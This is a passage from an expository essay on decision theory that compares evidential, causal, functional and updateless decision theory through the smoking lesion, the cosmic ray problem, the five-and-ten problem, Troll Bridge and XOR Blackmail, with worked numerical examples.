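Few people think the agent should abstain, since she would be giving up a pleasure to avoid bad news. In both this case and Newcomb's problem, something the agent can't physically influence determines whether she gets $1,000,000, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. Gibbard and Harper argued that a consistent agent must treat the two problems alike, either taking both boxes and smoking or taking one box and abstaining. But Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent who does best on average takes one box and smokes, as an FDT agent does.

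Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ in what a CDT agent would do if she could bind herself in advance. She would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes the forecast, because this raises her chance of getting the million, but she would refuse to commit to never smoking, because this does nothing for her chance of survival.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the smoking lesion to defend one-boxing. Two-boxers say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, which would explain EDT's success there if EDT were irrational on other grounds. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the smoking lesion provides those grounds, but that nobody can dismiss FDT in the same way, because FDT agents smoke.

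### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in 1981 and 1982 that an EDT agent would smoke after all, if she took account of what she knows about herself. As Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, reconstructs it, the argument starts from an assumption about how a common cause affects a rational person. Applied to the lesion, it runs:

1. The lesion affects a rational agent's choice only by affecting her beliefs and desires, and she believes this.
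2. She knows her beliefs and desires before she chooses.
3. Once she takes them into account, her choice tells her nothing more about the lesion. In other words, they screen off the choice from the lesion.
4. Cancer is therefore equally probable whether she smokes or abstains.
5. Since she prefers smoking whether or not she will get cancer, she smokes.

The tickle defense is named after a simplified version in which the lesion produces a noticeable "tickle", such as a craving. Eells's general argument uses a "metatickle", a proposition about the agent's beliefs and desires.

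To illustrate the third step, suppose that half of the same 1,600 people feel an urge to smoke, and that the urge is common among those with the lesion and rare among the rest.

| | Smokers with lesion | Smokers without | Abstainers with lesion | Abstainers without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge | 630 | 70 | 90 | 10 |
| No urge | 10 | 90 | 70 | 630 |

The columns add up to the earlier totals, so 80% of smokers still have the lesion. But among people with the urge, 90% of smokers have it and so do 90% of abstainers. Among people without the urge, the figure is 10% for both. Smokers have the lesion more often only because most of them feel the urge. An EDT agent who has noticed whether she feels it therefore calculates:

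| What she notices | Chance of the lesion | EU(smoke) | EU(abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge | 90%, whichever she does | $109,000 | $108,000 |
| No urge | 10%, whichever she does | $893,000 | $892,000 |

The urge is bad news, but acting on it adds no further bad news, and she smokes for the extra $1,000.

The assumptions about how the lesion works and about self-knowledge are both open to question. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz discusses a variant by Bas van Fraassen in which the faulty gene also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Smoking is then evidence of the gene even for someone who knows her desires. Ahmed replies that such a person can only choose whether to try to smoke. Trying isn't evidence of the gene, so an EDT agent should try. Schwarz finds this persuasive.

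Schwarz is more worried about self-knowledge. Ahmed suggests that an agent who didn't know her utilities couldn't apply decision theory. Schwarz answers that decision theory only requires her to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, which she can do without knowing what they are. He also doesn't think she can always discover her desires by deliberating. If she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, learning that she will is still bad news, and if she is certain, she has already made up her mind.

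Ahmed has another argument that assumes less. Suppose EDT recommends abstaining, and the agent knows that abstaining is better news and that this would be her only reason to abstain. If she abstains, she learns only that she acts on good news, which is no evidence about her genes. Abstaining is then not good news, which contradicts the supposition. Schwarz constructs a case where the agent lacks the knowledge this argument requires. The gene causes a desire to smoke so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. The agent doesn't have the gene, but she doesn't know this, and she likes smoking only mildly. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would be excellent evidence that she is healthy, and under EDT she abstains. Schwarz is "not fully convinced" that the story is coherent. If it is, the tickle defence protects EDT only for agents who know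 their own desires.

### Self-knowledge without limit

Even a small gap in the agent's self-knowledge matters at these stakes. Let g be the amount by which smoking still raises her probability of having the lesion, after she has taken account of everything she knows about herself. The advantage of smoking over abstaining is then

$1,000 − $980,000 × g

which is positive only if g is below about 0.00102. In the first table, g was 0.6. If introspection removed 99% of that correlation, it would leave a g of 0.006, and she would still abstain. The defence therefore needs nearly perfect self-knowledge when the prize is a thousand times the pleasure, and it needs more as the prize grows.

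An agent with perfect self-knowledge smokes, but the same reasoning leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The predictor presumably bases its forecast on something in her that also causes her choice. If that cause works through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the opaque box, so she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. Eells and Richard Jeffrey, the founder of EDT, both welcomed this result because they wanted EDT to agree with causal reasoning. But this defence is too great a concession for someone who favours EDT because it recommends one-boxing.

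Skyrms doubted that deliberation would get the agent that far. In his model, she has a probability x of taking both boxes, and x drifts towards whichever act currently looks better. The correlation between act and money is strong while she is undecided and fades as she becomes sure of either choice, so she drifts towards one box at first. As x approaches zero, the correlation becomes too weak to outweigh the extra $1,000, and she settles where the two acts look equally good. For example, if the correlation is 0.98 when x is one half and shrinks in proportion to x(1 − x), she settles at an x of about 0.00026. She becomes certain of taking both boxes only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure of it.

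Huttegger replies that a sophisticated agent has no reason to stop deliberating when two acts look equally good. She can keep learning about her own attitudes, which further weakens the correlation and makes taking both boxes look better. In his model, the correlation fades as she deliberates, even during a tie. She may lean towards taking one box for a while, but she ends up certain that she will take both.

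He allows an exception for an agent who believes that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. Her choice then remains evidence about what is in the box however long she reflects, and she may take only one box. Huttegger says that she doesn't regard herself as acting "with integrity", since she thinks something other than her beliefs, desires and standard of choice is influencing her. Lewis had granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge never faces a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of the theories, and that an imperfect agent may also be unable to work out what causes what.

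An EDT agent with partial self-knowledge can even smoke and take one box, the combination that Yudkowsky and Soares want. She might learn all there is to know about the lesion from a craving, and still have no idea what a predictor has found in a scan of her brain. This is an awkward way to defend EDT, because she would start taking both boxes if she knew herself as well as the predictor does. An FDT agent's reason for one-boxing doesn't depend on such ignorance.

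### Ratifiability

In 1983 Jeffrey proposed another repair, which requires rational agents to choose ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if, assuming the agent's final decision is to perform it, performing it looks at least as good as performing any alternative. The proposal separates deciding on an act from performing it, since someone might decide to smoke and then fail to.

If the lesion affects only the decision, smoking is the only ratifiable act. If the agent decides to smoke, her chance of escaping cancer is 0.206 whatever she then does, so smoking is worth $207,000 and abstaining $206,000. If she decides to abstain, the chance is 0.794, so smoking is worth $795,000 and abstaining $794,000, and she would do better to go back on her decision. Two-boxing is likewise the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem. Ratifiability doesn't help with van Fraassen's gene, which acts between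 the decision and the smoking, because smoking would be further bad news even after a decision to smoke.

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that the ratifiability requirement can forbid every act. In his best-known example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but not at the cost of his own life, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose he values a world without psychopaths at 100, his own death at −1,000 and leaving things as they are at 0, and is 95% likely to be a psychopath if he decides to press and 5% likely if he decides not to. If he decides to press, the expected value of pressing is 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 1,000 = −945, so he should refrain. If he decides to refrain, the expected value of pressing is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so he should press. Neither act is ratifiable, although refraining seems plainly right.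 EDT without the requirement gets this case right, because it compares −945 for pressing with 0 for refraining.

One could apply the ratifiability requirement only when some act satisfies it, and otherwise use ordinary EDT. Egan objects to this with a three-option smoking case. Cigar smokers would typically be better off with cigarettes, cigarette smokers would be better off with cigars, and both would be worse off abstaining. Abstainers are best off as they are. Abstaining is the only ratifiable act, but Egan thinks it is the wrong choice for someone confident that she is the smoking type. *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), a blog post on his paper, concludes that nobody has an adequate formal version of the principle "do what's most likely to bring about the best results."

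### Robots that don't know what they want

Abram Demski thinks the original smoking lesion is ill-posed. It assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, but if they were all EDT agents who knew the set-up, none of them would be inclined to. His "Smoking Lesion Steelman" is an attempt to repair the problem and to block the tickle defence. (To steelman an argument is to put it in its strongest form.)

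The agents are robots, half of which like smoking. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of utility and costs the others 1, and every robot assigns −100 to being destroyed. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether or not they smoke. Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that chooses acts using those beliefs and its utility function. The belief module can't access the utility function or observe the other module. A robot therefore acts on its desires without knowing what they are, and can learn them only from its own choice.

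Suppose the robots follow EDT, except that each picks an act it doesn't favour with a small probability, say 1%, so that every act has a defined expected utility. If smoke-lovers smoked no more often than the others, smoking wouldn't be evidence of being on the list, and they would all want to smoke. But if they all smoked, smoking would make it almost certain that they were on the list, and they would all want to abstain. The population settles where smoke-lovers find the two acts equally good. Smoking must then raise the probability of being a smoke-lover by 0.1, so that the expected loss of 0.1 × 100 equals the 10 units of pleasure. This happens when smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time. They give up nearly all the pleasure of smoking, and the hunter destroys them anyway, whereas CDT smoke-lovers would smoke.

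The tickle defence doesn't apply here, because the robots have nothing to introspect. Demski adds that updatelessness doesn't help either, since the robots have no standpoint of greater ignorance from which they could usefully choose a policy. If he is right, updateless EDT also gives bad advice in this case, and one needs causal or logical dependence. But he admits that the robots are badly designed and that he has no example with a better design.

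A commenter replied that the same bad design produces a counterexample to CDT. Suppose the robots no longer mind being destroyed, and smoking makes a smoke-lover happy for a while and then terribly ill. A smoke-lover that smokes gains 10 if the hunter destroys it before the illness, and otherwise loses 90. The other robots never want to smoke. The hunter destroys every smoke-lover, so each of them would in fact gain 10 by smoking. A CDT smoke-lover that gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list calculates 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40 and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers smoke, so if it smokes, it is on the list. It therefore smokes and gains 10.

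Another commenter defended CDT's answer, arguing that a robot that can't tell what it is should be cautious, and that any feeling of attraction to smoking would be extra evidence, which the story rules out. But CDT's defenders can't easily use this reply and keep the original steelman as an objection to EDT. In both stories, the robot calculates probabilities without considering its tastes, then multiplies them by utilities that reflect those tastes. The commenter who proposed the counterexample thought this mismatch was the real fault, and it affects both theories.

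### Who ends up better off?

The June 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* turns the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against FDT. It argues that EDT agents are less likely to smoke, so on average they end up healthier and better off. FDT's defenders may answer that average wealth isn't what matters, but then they can't appeal to it in Newcomb's problem.

In the first table, abstainers average $794,000 and smokers $207,000 because abstainers have the lesion less often. This doesn't support the essay's claim, since nothing in the problem implies that EDT agents have the lesion less often than anyone else. If half of them have it and they all abstain, they average $500,000. FDT agents with the same rate of lesions would all smoke and average $501,000. The essay's claim is true only if the lesion also makes people less likely to follow EDT. In that case EDT agents would be healthier, but each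 of them would still gain $1,000 by smoking.

Two-boxers make the same complaint about one-boxers, who could each have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes once they were filled. But changing policy beforehand has opposite effects in the two problems. If a population of two-boxers switches to one-boxing before a 99% accurate predictor examines them, their average winnings rise by $979,000, whereas a population of smokers that quits before anyone falls ill ends up $1,000 worse off on average.

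## An agent that can predict its own choice

The EDT agent in the smoking lesion problem chose better the more she knew about her own motives. But if she knows herself well enough to predict her choice, EDT may give her no way to evaluate the alternative.

Suppose an EDT agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses this "five-and-ten problem" because the right answer is obvious. If the agent is certain that she will take the $5, the expected utility of taking the $10 is undefined, just as the expected utility of one-boxing was undefined for the agent certain of taking both boxes. She therefore leaves the $10 out of the comparison and takes the $5, as she expected to. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with making the general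 point in 1977 that sufficiently extreme beliefs about her own choice can make an EDT agent do anything, whatever else she knows.

People are rarely that certain of what they will do, but a computer program that can read its own source code might be. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) considers a deterministic program in a deterministic world. If the program has an accurate enough description of that world, it assigns probability zero to every act except the one it will take. The better the program understands itself and its surroundings, the fewer acts it can evaluate using EDT.

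### The cosmic ray problem

Defenders of EDT usually answer that nobody should be completely certain of her own choice, since a cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her do something else. Yudkowsky and Soares devised the cosmic ray problem in response. An agent may take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny probability that a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

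Suppose she believes that she takes the $1 unless a ray strikes. If she takes the $100, then, a ray must have struck her, and she ends up $900 worse off. If she takes the $1, she is almost certainly healthy and $1 better off. So she takes the $1, and her belief is true. She really does take the $100 only when a ray strikes, and she really does lose $900 when that happens. The opposite belief would also have confirmed itself:

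| What she expects to do unless a ray strikes | EU(take $1) | EU(take $100) |
|---|---|---|
| Take $1 | about $1 | −$900 |
| Take $100 | −$999 | about $100 |

CDT and FDT agents take the $100 whichever belief they start with. They don't think their choice of bill affects the chance of a ray, so the expected cost of the check-up is the same tiny amount whichever bill they take. If someone tells them that they only ever take the $100 when a ray strikes, they take it anyway, which shows that the claim is false.

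The tickle defence doesn't help an EDT agent here, because the ray doesn't act through her beliefs and desires. Ratifiability doesn't help either. Once she has decided to take the $1, taking the $100 would be a sign of a ray, so her decision is ratifiable.

However, she must be extraordinarily sure of herself to make this mistake. Let r be the probability of a ray and s her probability that, without one, she would take the $100. Then

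P(ray ∣ takes $100) = r(1 − s) / [r(1 − s) + s(1 − r)]

She takes the $1 only if this exceeds about 0.099, the point above which the expected cost of the check-up is more than the extra $99. For a small r, that requires s to be below about 9r. If a ray makes one choice in a billion go wrong, she takes the $1 only if she thinks her chance of choosing the $100 is less than about nine in a billion. An agent who starts out undecided takes the $100, and can then expect to take it in future.

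EDT's defenders can therefore ask where the damaging belief came from. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their equation for EDT doesn't address how an agent should form consistent initial beliefs about her own acts. But the belief is accurate, so an EDT agent who somehow acquires it has no evidence against it and no reason to choose differently. The case shows that EDT lets a bad habit sustain itself, which is a weaker objection than saying that EDT leads a sensible agent into one.

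### Trembles and the chicken rule

If an agent must give every available act a positive probability, then every probability conditional on one of those acts is defined. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, impose this requirement on the agent's model of the world. Their agents follow deterministic policies, however, so the model is wrong about the agent. They accept this mismatch because they are studying problems in planning rather than modelling. An agent intelligent enough to work out its own policy would still have to give positive probability to acts it could work out it will not take.

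Even then, the conditional probabilities may mislead. The agent in the cosmic ray problem gives both acts a positive probability and still takes the $1. Soares and Fallenstein had already described an agent that expects to choose badly unless a cosmic ray strikes, and that would pay a large sum to be reset if it found itself choosing well. They think the deeper problem is that a conditional probability reflects whatever would in fact make the agent take an unusual act, such as a hardware fault, but the agent wants to know what the act would achieve.

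Another repair is to make the agent occasionally pick an act at random. Suppose that in 1% of her choices she tosses a fair coin to decide between the $1 and the $100. She now takes the $100 by chance at least once in 200 choices on average, and a ray causes only about one in five million of those occasions. The expected cost of the check-up falls to a fiftieth of a cent, so she takes the $100 whenever she isn't choosing at random. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that sometimes acts at random and faces similar choices often enough can eventually learn what each act leads to, under some further assumptions.

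The drawback is that she sometimes takes an act she knows to be worse. In the five-and-ten problem, a 1% tremble loses her an average of 2.5 cents per choice. But an agent who might tremble in any choice will occasionally do something disastrous, such as drive off a cliff.

The "chicken rule" seems less harmful than trembling. Under this rule, the agent immediately takes any act to which she gives probability zero. An agent with consistent beliefs never needs to apply it, because being certain that she won't take an act would make her take it. Every act therefore keeps a positive probability, and the rule never makes her do anything foolish. This prevents undefined probabilities but doesn't solve the cosmic-ray problem, since taking the $100 already had a positive probability. The rule can be strengthened to cover any act whose probability falls below some small threshold. An agent confident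 of taking the $1 would then take the $100. But she would also take other acts merely because she was confident she wouldn't, so the stronger rule has much the same drawback as trembling.

### Agents that choose by proof

FDT and UDT agents also have to consider acts they won't take, and one proposal is that they do this by looking for proofs. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe a "proof-based UDT" that reasons from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers in which one can also represent computer programs. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it tries to prove, for each act, that taking it leads to that outcome, and it takes the first act for which it finds a proof. If it finds none, it takes a default act.

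Against an identical twin, the agent finds no proof that it can exploit the other player, so it moves on to the next best outcome, proves that cooperating leads there, and cooperates. Nobody has to tell it which parts of the world are copies of itself. No real machine could carry out this procedure, because it requires knowing for certain whether a proof exists, but Soares and Fallenstein intend it as a definition of the best choice.

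The trouble arises because, in ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true. So if an agent won't take the $10, then "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" are both true. An agent that could prove it wouldn't take the $10 could prove both statements.

*Embedded Agency* describes a simple program that goes wrong in this way. The program spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leads to a higher payoff than taking the $10. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds one and takes the $5, although one would expect it to find nothing and take the $10.

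The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose one can prove, from a suitable set of axioms, that *if* a statement has a proof from those axioms, it is true. By Löb's theorem, one can then prove the statement itself. Take the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If this has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5. The first half of the statement is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. So a proof of the statement would make it true. The agent can establish this by examining its own program, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and it takes the $5.

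*Embedded Agency* calls this a "spurious proof", although every step is valid. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that the $10 is worth less, and it can prove this only because it rejects the $10. Its belief, like that of the EDT agent who expects to take the $1, is true because of its own choice. A longer search doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

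One might instead let the agent search for proofs about the payoffs from shortest to longest and act on the first it finds. In this simple case, it would quickly prove that the $10 bill is worth $10. But spurious proofs can also be short. If someone replaces the set-up with an equivalent one that is harder to follow, the spurious proof hardly grows, and the genuine proof becomes the longer of the two. A little uncertainty doesn't necessarily help either, because an agent that is only 95% sure it is in the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%.

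Proof-based UDT does better when it reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein report an argument by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. If the agent could prove that it won't take a certain act, it could then prove that the act leads to the best outcome on its list. It checks the best outcome first, so it would take either that act, contradicting its proof, or another act that it had proved equally good. So if the axioms are consistent, the agent either gets the best outcome or never finds a proof that rules out one of its own acts, and its search has the same effect as a chicken rule.

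The protection covers only the agent's reasoning about itself. If the agent uses the same method to advise a program that always picks the worst of three options, it can prove that the program won't pick the middle one. It can then prove that picking the middle one would lead to the best outcome, and may recommend it. The method also requires the agent to prove what the outcomes will be, so it doesn't suit a world with chance events. A probabilistic version would have to condition on outputs the program won't give, and UDT would then have the problem EDT had with the $10 bill.

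### Troll Bridge

The protected agent has its own difficulty, which Abram Demski describes in *Troll Bridge*, crediting the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. Crossing safely is worth 10, and taking a worse route through the stream is worth 0. If the troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it, the agent gets −10. The troll does this only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the purely logical version, the agent reasons from Peano arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

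The agent takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays off the bridge if it can prove nothing. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument runs:

1. Suppose the agent can prove P but crosses anyway.
2. Its program lets it cross only if it has also proved that crossing has a better payoff.
3. From the two different payoffs, it can prove that it doesn't cross. It can also check that its proof of the better payoff makes it cross. Its axioms therefore lead to a contradiction.
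4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this from its own program and the troll's rule.
6. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove P.

The agent can easily prove that staying off the bridge is worth 0, so it does not cross. If arithmetic is consistent, as most people think, the troll's condition is never met.

In this version, Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, but not to its refusal to cross. A consistent agent of this type can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it can't prove the bridge safe, and it doesn't act without proof. It should be unsure whether the bridge would explode, but it reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

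In a second version, the agent follows EDT, so it weighs probabilities and could cross as a calculated risk. It uses the chicken rule and gives probability zero to anything it can disprove. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. It then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. Again, a proof that crossing leads to −10 would make that claim true, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it.

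The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose an explosion reduces the payoff by only a millionth of a unit. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent's reasoning is inconsistent would value crossing at about 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. The agent values crossing at minus one millionth and doesn't cross, because staying is worth 0.

The same argument applies to EDT agents that tremble, if they also reason about proofs and the troll punishes random crossings. Demski says it also applies to agents that use logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as proofs are found, though he omits the derivation. Such an agent may cross for a long time, getting 10 nearly every time, until it finds the proof and stops. A simple trial-and-error learner that does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts out expecting a good result.

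Updatelessness doesn't help, because the agent observes nothing before it chooses. Updateless EDT faces the same comparison, and proof-based UDT refuses to cross. FDT in its published form avoids the problem, but only because someone has to supply its graph of logical dependence. If the graph has no arrow from the agent's output to the consistency of arithmetic, the agent treats the risk of an explosion as small and fixed, and crosses.

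### Is refusing a mistake?

One of Demski's readers thought the first agent's reasoning sounded sane when put in plain words. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved that it is consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so the bridge would blow up. Others who favour proof-based theories accept that the agent controls whether arithmetic is consistent. Demski regards this claim as the crux of the dispute.

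He compared the agent to a chess player who could put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she doesn't make the move. When readers pressed him, he conceded that it can be sensible to treat a foolish-looking move as a sign that more will follow. But he thought the reasoning was circular if her only reason for calling the move foolish was the blunders she expected to come after it. He was willing to accept that the proof-based agent might be sane, since it would never take a risk unless something had gone wrong. He still thought the EDT agent's reasoning was "completely wrong", because it could have taken the risk and had no independent reason to think crossing was foolish.

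Another objection is that the argument depends on small details of the agent's program, since the proof fails if the first agent crosses by default. Demski replies that one can change the troll's rule so that it blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. But this makes the troll look unfair by the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares apply to Newcomb's problem, because it responds to the agent's reasons for crossing and not just to the choice. That unfairness would be a good defense of the agent if the only complaint were that it misses out on 10 units, but it doesn't explain why the agent should be certain of an explosion.

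Demski also sees a close parallel between the two problems, and calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". An inconsistency in the agent's logic would cause both the crossing and the explosion, just as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The agent treats crossing as a sign of the inconsistency, so it refuses to cross. He considers proof-based UDT close to EDT because both evaluate an act by adding it to what the agent knows and seeing what follows.

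### Whether more intelligence helps

Extra reasoning power makes the agent at Troll Bridge worse off. An agent that knew every consequence of its axioms would immediately refuse to cross, while a slower one might cross many times before finding the proof. One reader doubted that Löb's theorem applies to an agent that can search for proofs for only a limited time. Demski pointed to Andrew Critch's version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources, but acknowledged that it requires further assumptions.

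Another reader suggested that the agent notice that this line of thought is dangerous and stop thinking. Demski answered that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its beliefs had become reliable. It would also be unable to correct itself if it wrongly judged some line of thought harmful. He prefers an agent that learns from experience what its acts lead to and trusts this over what it can prove. After many safe crossings, it would keep crossing. Its expectations about an act could then contradict its own theorems, but he thinks any solution must accept some drawback like this.

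Reasoning with probabilities removes a related obstacle. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Löb's theorem makes it hard for agents to trust that they will keep their own properties over time if they rely on proof, but not if they reason probabilistically. At Troll Bridge, however, the EDT agent already reasons with probabilities, and it still refuses to cross because it gives probability one to whatever it has proved.

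Unlimited intelligence therefore doesn't in itself favour EDT or UDT. It makes an EDT agent more likely to foresee its choice, and it lets a proof-based UDT agent find more proofs that could mislead it. FDT has an advantage in the cosmic ray problem because the graph is easy to draw there, since everyone agrees that taking a $100 bill doesn't attract cosmic rays. In harder cases, greater intelligence would let an FDT agent work out how to draw the graph only if there were a correct account of logical dependence to discover.

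## The blackmail letter about termites

In the cosmic ray problem, an EDT agent takes the smaller bill only if she starts out almost certain that she will. Critics of EDT also describe a case in which she loses money even if she starts out undecided. Levinstein and Soares call it XOR Blackmail in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), after the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

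An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the rumour is true, in which case the damage will cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether it is true, and forecasts what she would do if she received a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these holds:

1. The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
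2. The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule without revealing which of the two holds. The agent receives it and has to decide whether to pay.

Suppose first that the predictor never errs. If she has the letter and pays, the house has no termites and she loses $1,000. If she has it and refuses, the house has termites and she loses $1,000,000. An EDT agent therefore pays.

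An EDT agent also pays if the predictor is fallible. Suppose the forecasts are right 99% of the time, and consider 10,000 agents who would refuse. About 100 of them have termites, and 99 of those get the letter. Another 99 of the 9,900 with sound houses get it because the predictor wrongly expects them to pay. A refuser who gets the letter therefore has a 50% chance of termites and an expected loss of $500,000. A payer who gets it has about a one in 10,000 chance of termites and an expected loss of about $1,100. At these stakes, an EDT agent pays as long as the predictor's accuracy is above about 51.3%.

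### Before the letter arrives

The options look different to someone who hasn't yet received a letter. With an infallible predictor, the outcomes are:

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

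Payers have termites exactly as often as refusers, and they lose a further $990 on average because 99% of them get the letter and pay. (Levinstein and Soares put the difference at $1,000, because their formula charges payers even when no letter comes.)

An FDT agent refuses to pay because the output of her decision function affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares answers a correspondent's questions about this reasoning and describes the choice as whether to spend $1,000 to ensure that the letter arrives only when there are no termites.

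A CDT agent refuses to pay because paying would cost her $1,000 and can't remove termites, however likely she thinks they are after reading the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT and FDT agents both refuse but disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. An FDT agent with termites would say that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not written to her. A CDT agent with termites would say that she would still have received the letter and would have lost $1,000 on top of the termite damage, which requires an infallible predictor to have made a mistake.

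An updateless EDT agent refuses without using any notion of logical dependence. Under her prior, her policy is no evidence about termites, so she calculates the same two averages as in the table. She would pay if her prior linked a policy of paying to a lower chance of termites, for example because careful homeowners were both readier to pay and less likely to have them. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the rate of infestation would be enough. That case would be another version of the smoking lesion, and an FDT agent would still refuse.

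### Which homeowners to compare

A defender of EDT can answer that the agent has the letter, so what happens to people who never got one is no longer relevant to her. Out of 10,000 payers, 9,900 get the letter, and all of those have sound houses and lose only $1,000. Out of 10,000 refusers, 100 get the letter, and all of those lose $1,000,000. On this argument, someone who holds the letter and wants to be in the luckier group should pay.

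Her critics compare all payers with all refusers, including those who get no letter. The payers lose $109.9 million altogether and the refusers $100 million. The predictor never writes to the 100 payers with termites or the 9,900 refusers without them, so the payers who get letters look more fortunate than the refusers who do because their houses are free of termites.

We can also group homeowners by whether their houses have termites. Payers and refusers with termites lose the same amount, but among people without termites, payers lose $1,000 more. Two-boxers make a similar comparison when they reply to "Why ain'cha rich?". *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) sums up their reply as the point that one-boxers merely tend to walk into better rooms. In Newcomb's problem, comparing everyone favours one-boxing, while comparing people whose boxes have the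 same contents favours two-boxing. In XOR Blackmail, both comparisons favour refusing, and only the comparison among people who receive the letter favours paying.

The dispute also depends on how to understand the sentence "if I pay, I have no termites". It is certainly true as an inference from an honest letter but false as a claim about what paying achieves, and Soares thinks the agent shouldn't say it even after receiving the letter. Pointing out that paying has no effect on termites won't persuade a convinced evidential theorist, because she already agrees and denies that her choice should depend on whether it does.

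The $990 is harder for her to dismiss, because she accepts the calculation herself. Before any letter arrives, she would give up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues more generally that an agent may commit herself in advance to acts she wouldn't endorse without the commitment. On that view, she can reasonably want to be bound before the letter comes and want to pay afterwards, because she knows different things at the two times. But she then has to accept that, unless she binds herself in time, she will predictably make the payment she had wanted to prevent.

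Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for this charge, because FDT agents also take one box, though not for the news it gives them. XOR Blackmail is better evidence because CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay. However, it still needs an exotic predictor, and Isaacs and Levinstein prefer their own case, in which an EDT agent pays for better news without such a predictor.

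### Would she pay if she knew herself completely?

In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion influenced the agent's choice through her desires, so once she noticed those desires, her choice gave her no further evidence about the lesion. The termites don't influence her choice, and before the letter arrives, her willingness to pay is no evidence about them. The letter's arrival links the two because both help determine whether she gets it. Similarly, if you toss two coins, neither result is evidence about the other until you learn that exactly one landed heads. Then you can infer either result from the other.

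If the predictor never errs, an agent who receives the letter and pays can infer that her house has no termites, whatever she knows about her motives. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the tickle defence doesn't help, and that she pays even with perfect self-knowledge.

Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement doesn't help either, because paying is the only ratifiable act. The predictor forecasts the payment itself, not just the decision to pay. So if she decided to refuse but then paid, an honest letter would mean that her house was sound, and she would therefore do better by paying. If she decided to pay, she would have no such reason to change her mind.

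The EDT agent refuses only if she is certain that she won't pay, because the expected utility of paying is then undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares, following James Joyce, object that a theory of rational choice can't depend on somebody else working out the best act and convincing the agent that she will take it. Trembles and the chicken rule make her pay, since both keep the probability of paying above zero.

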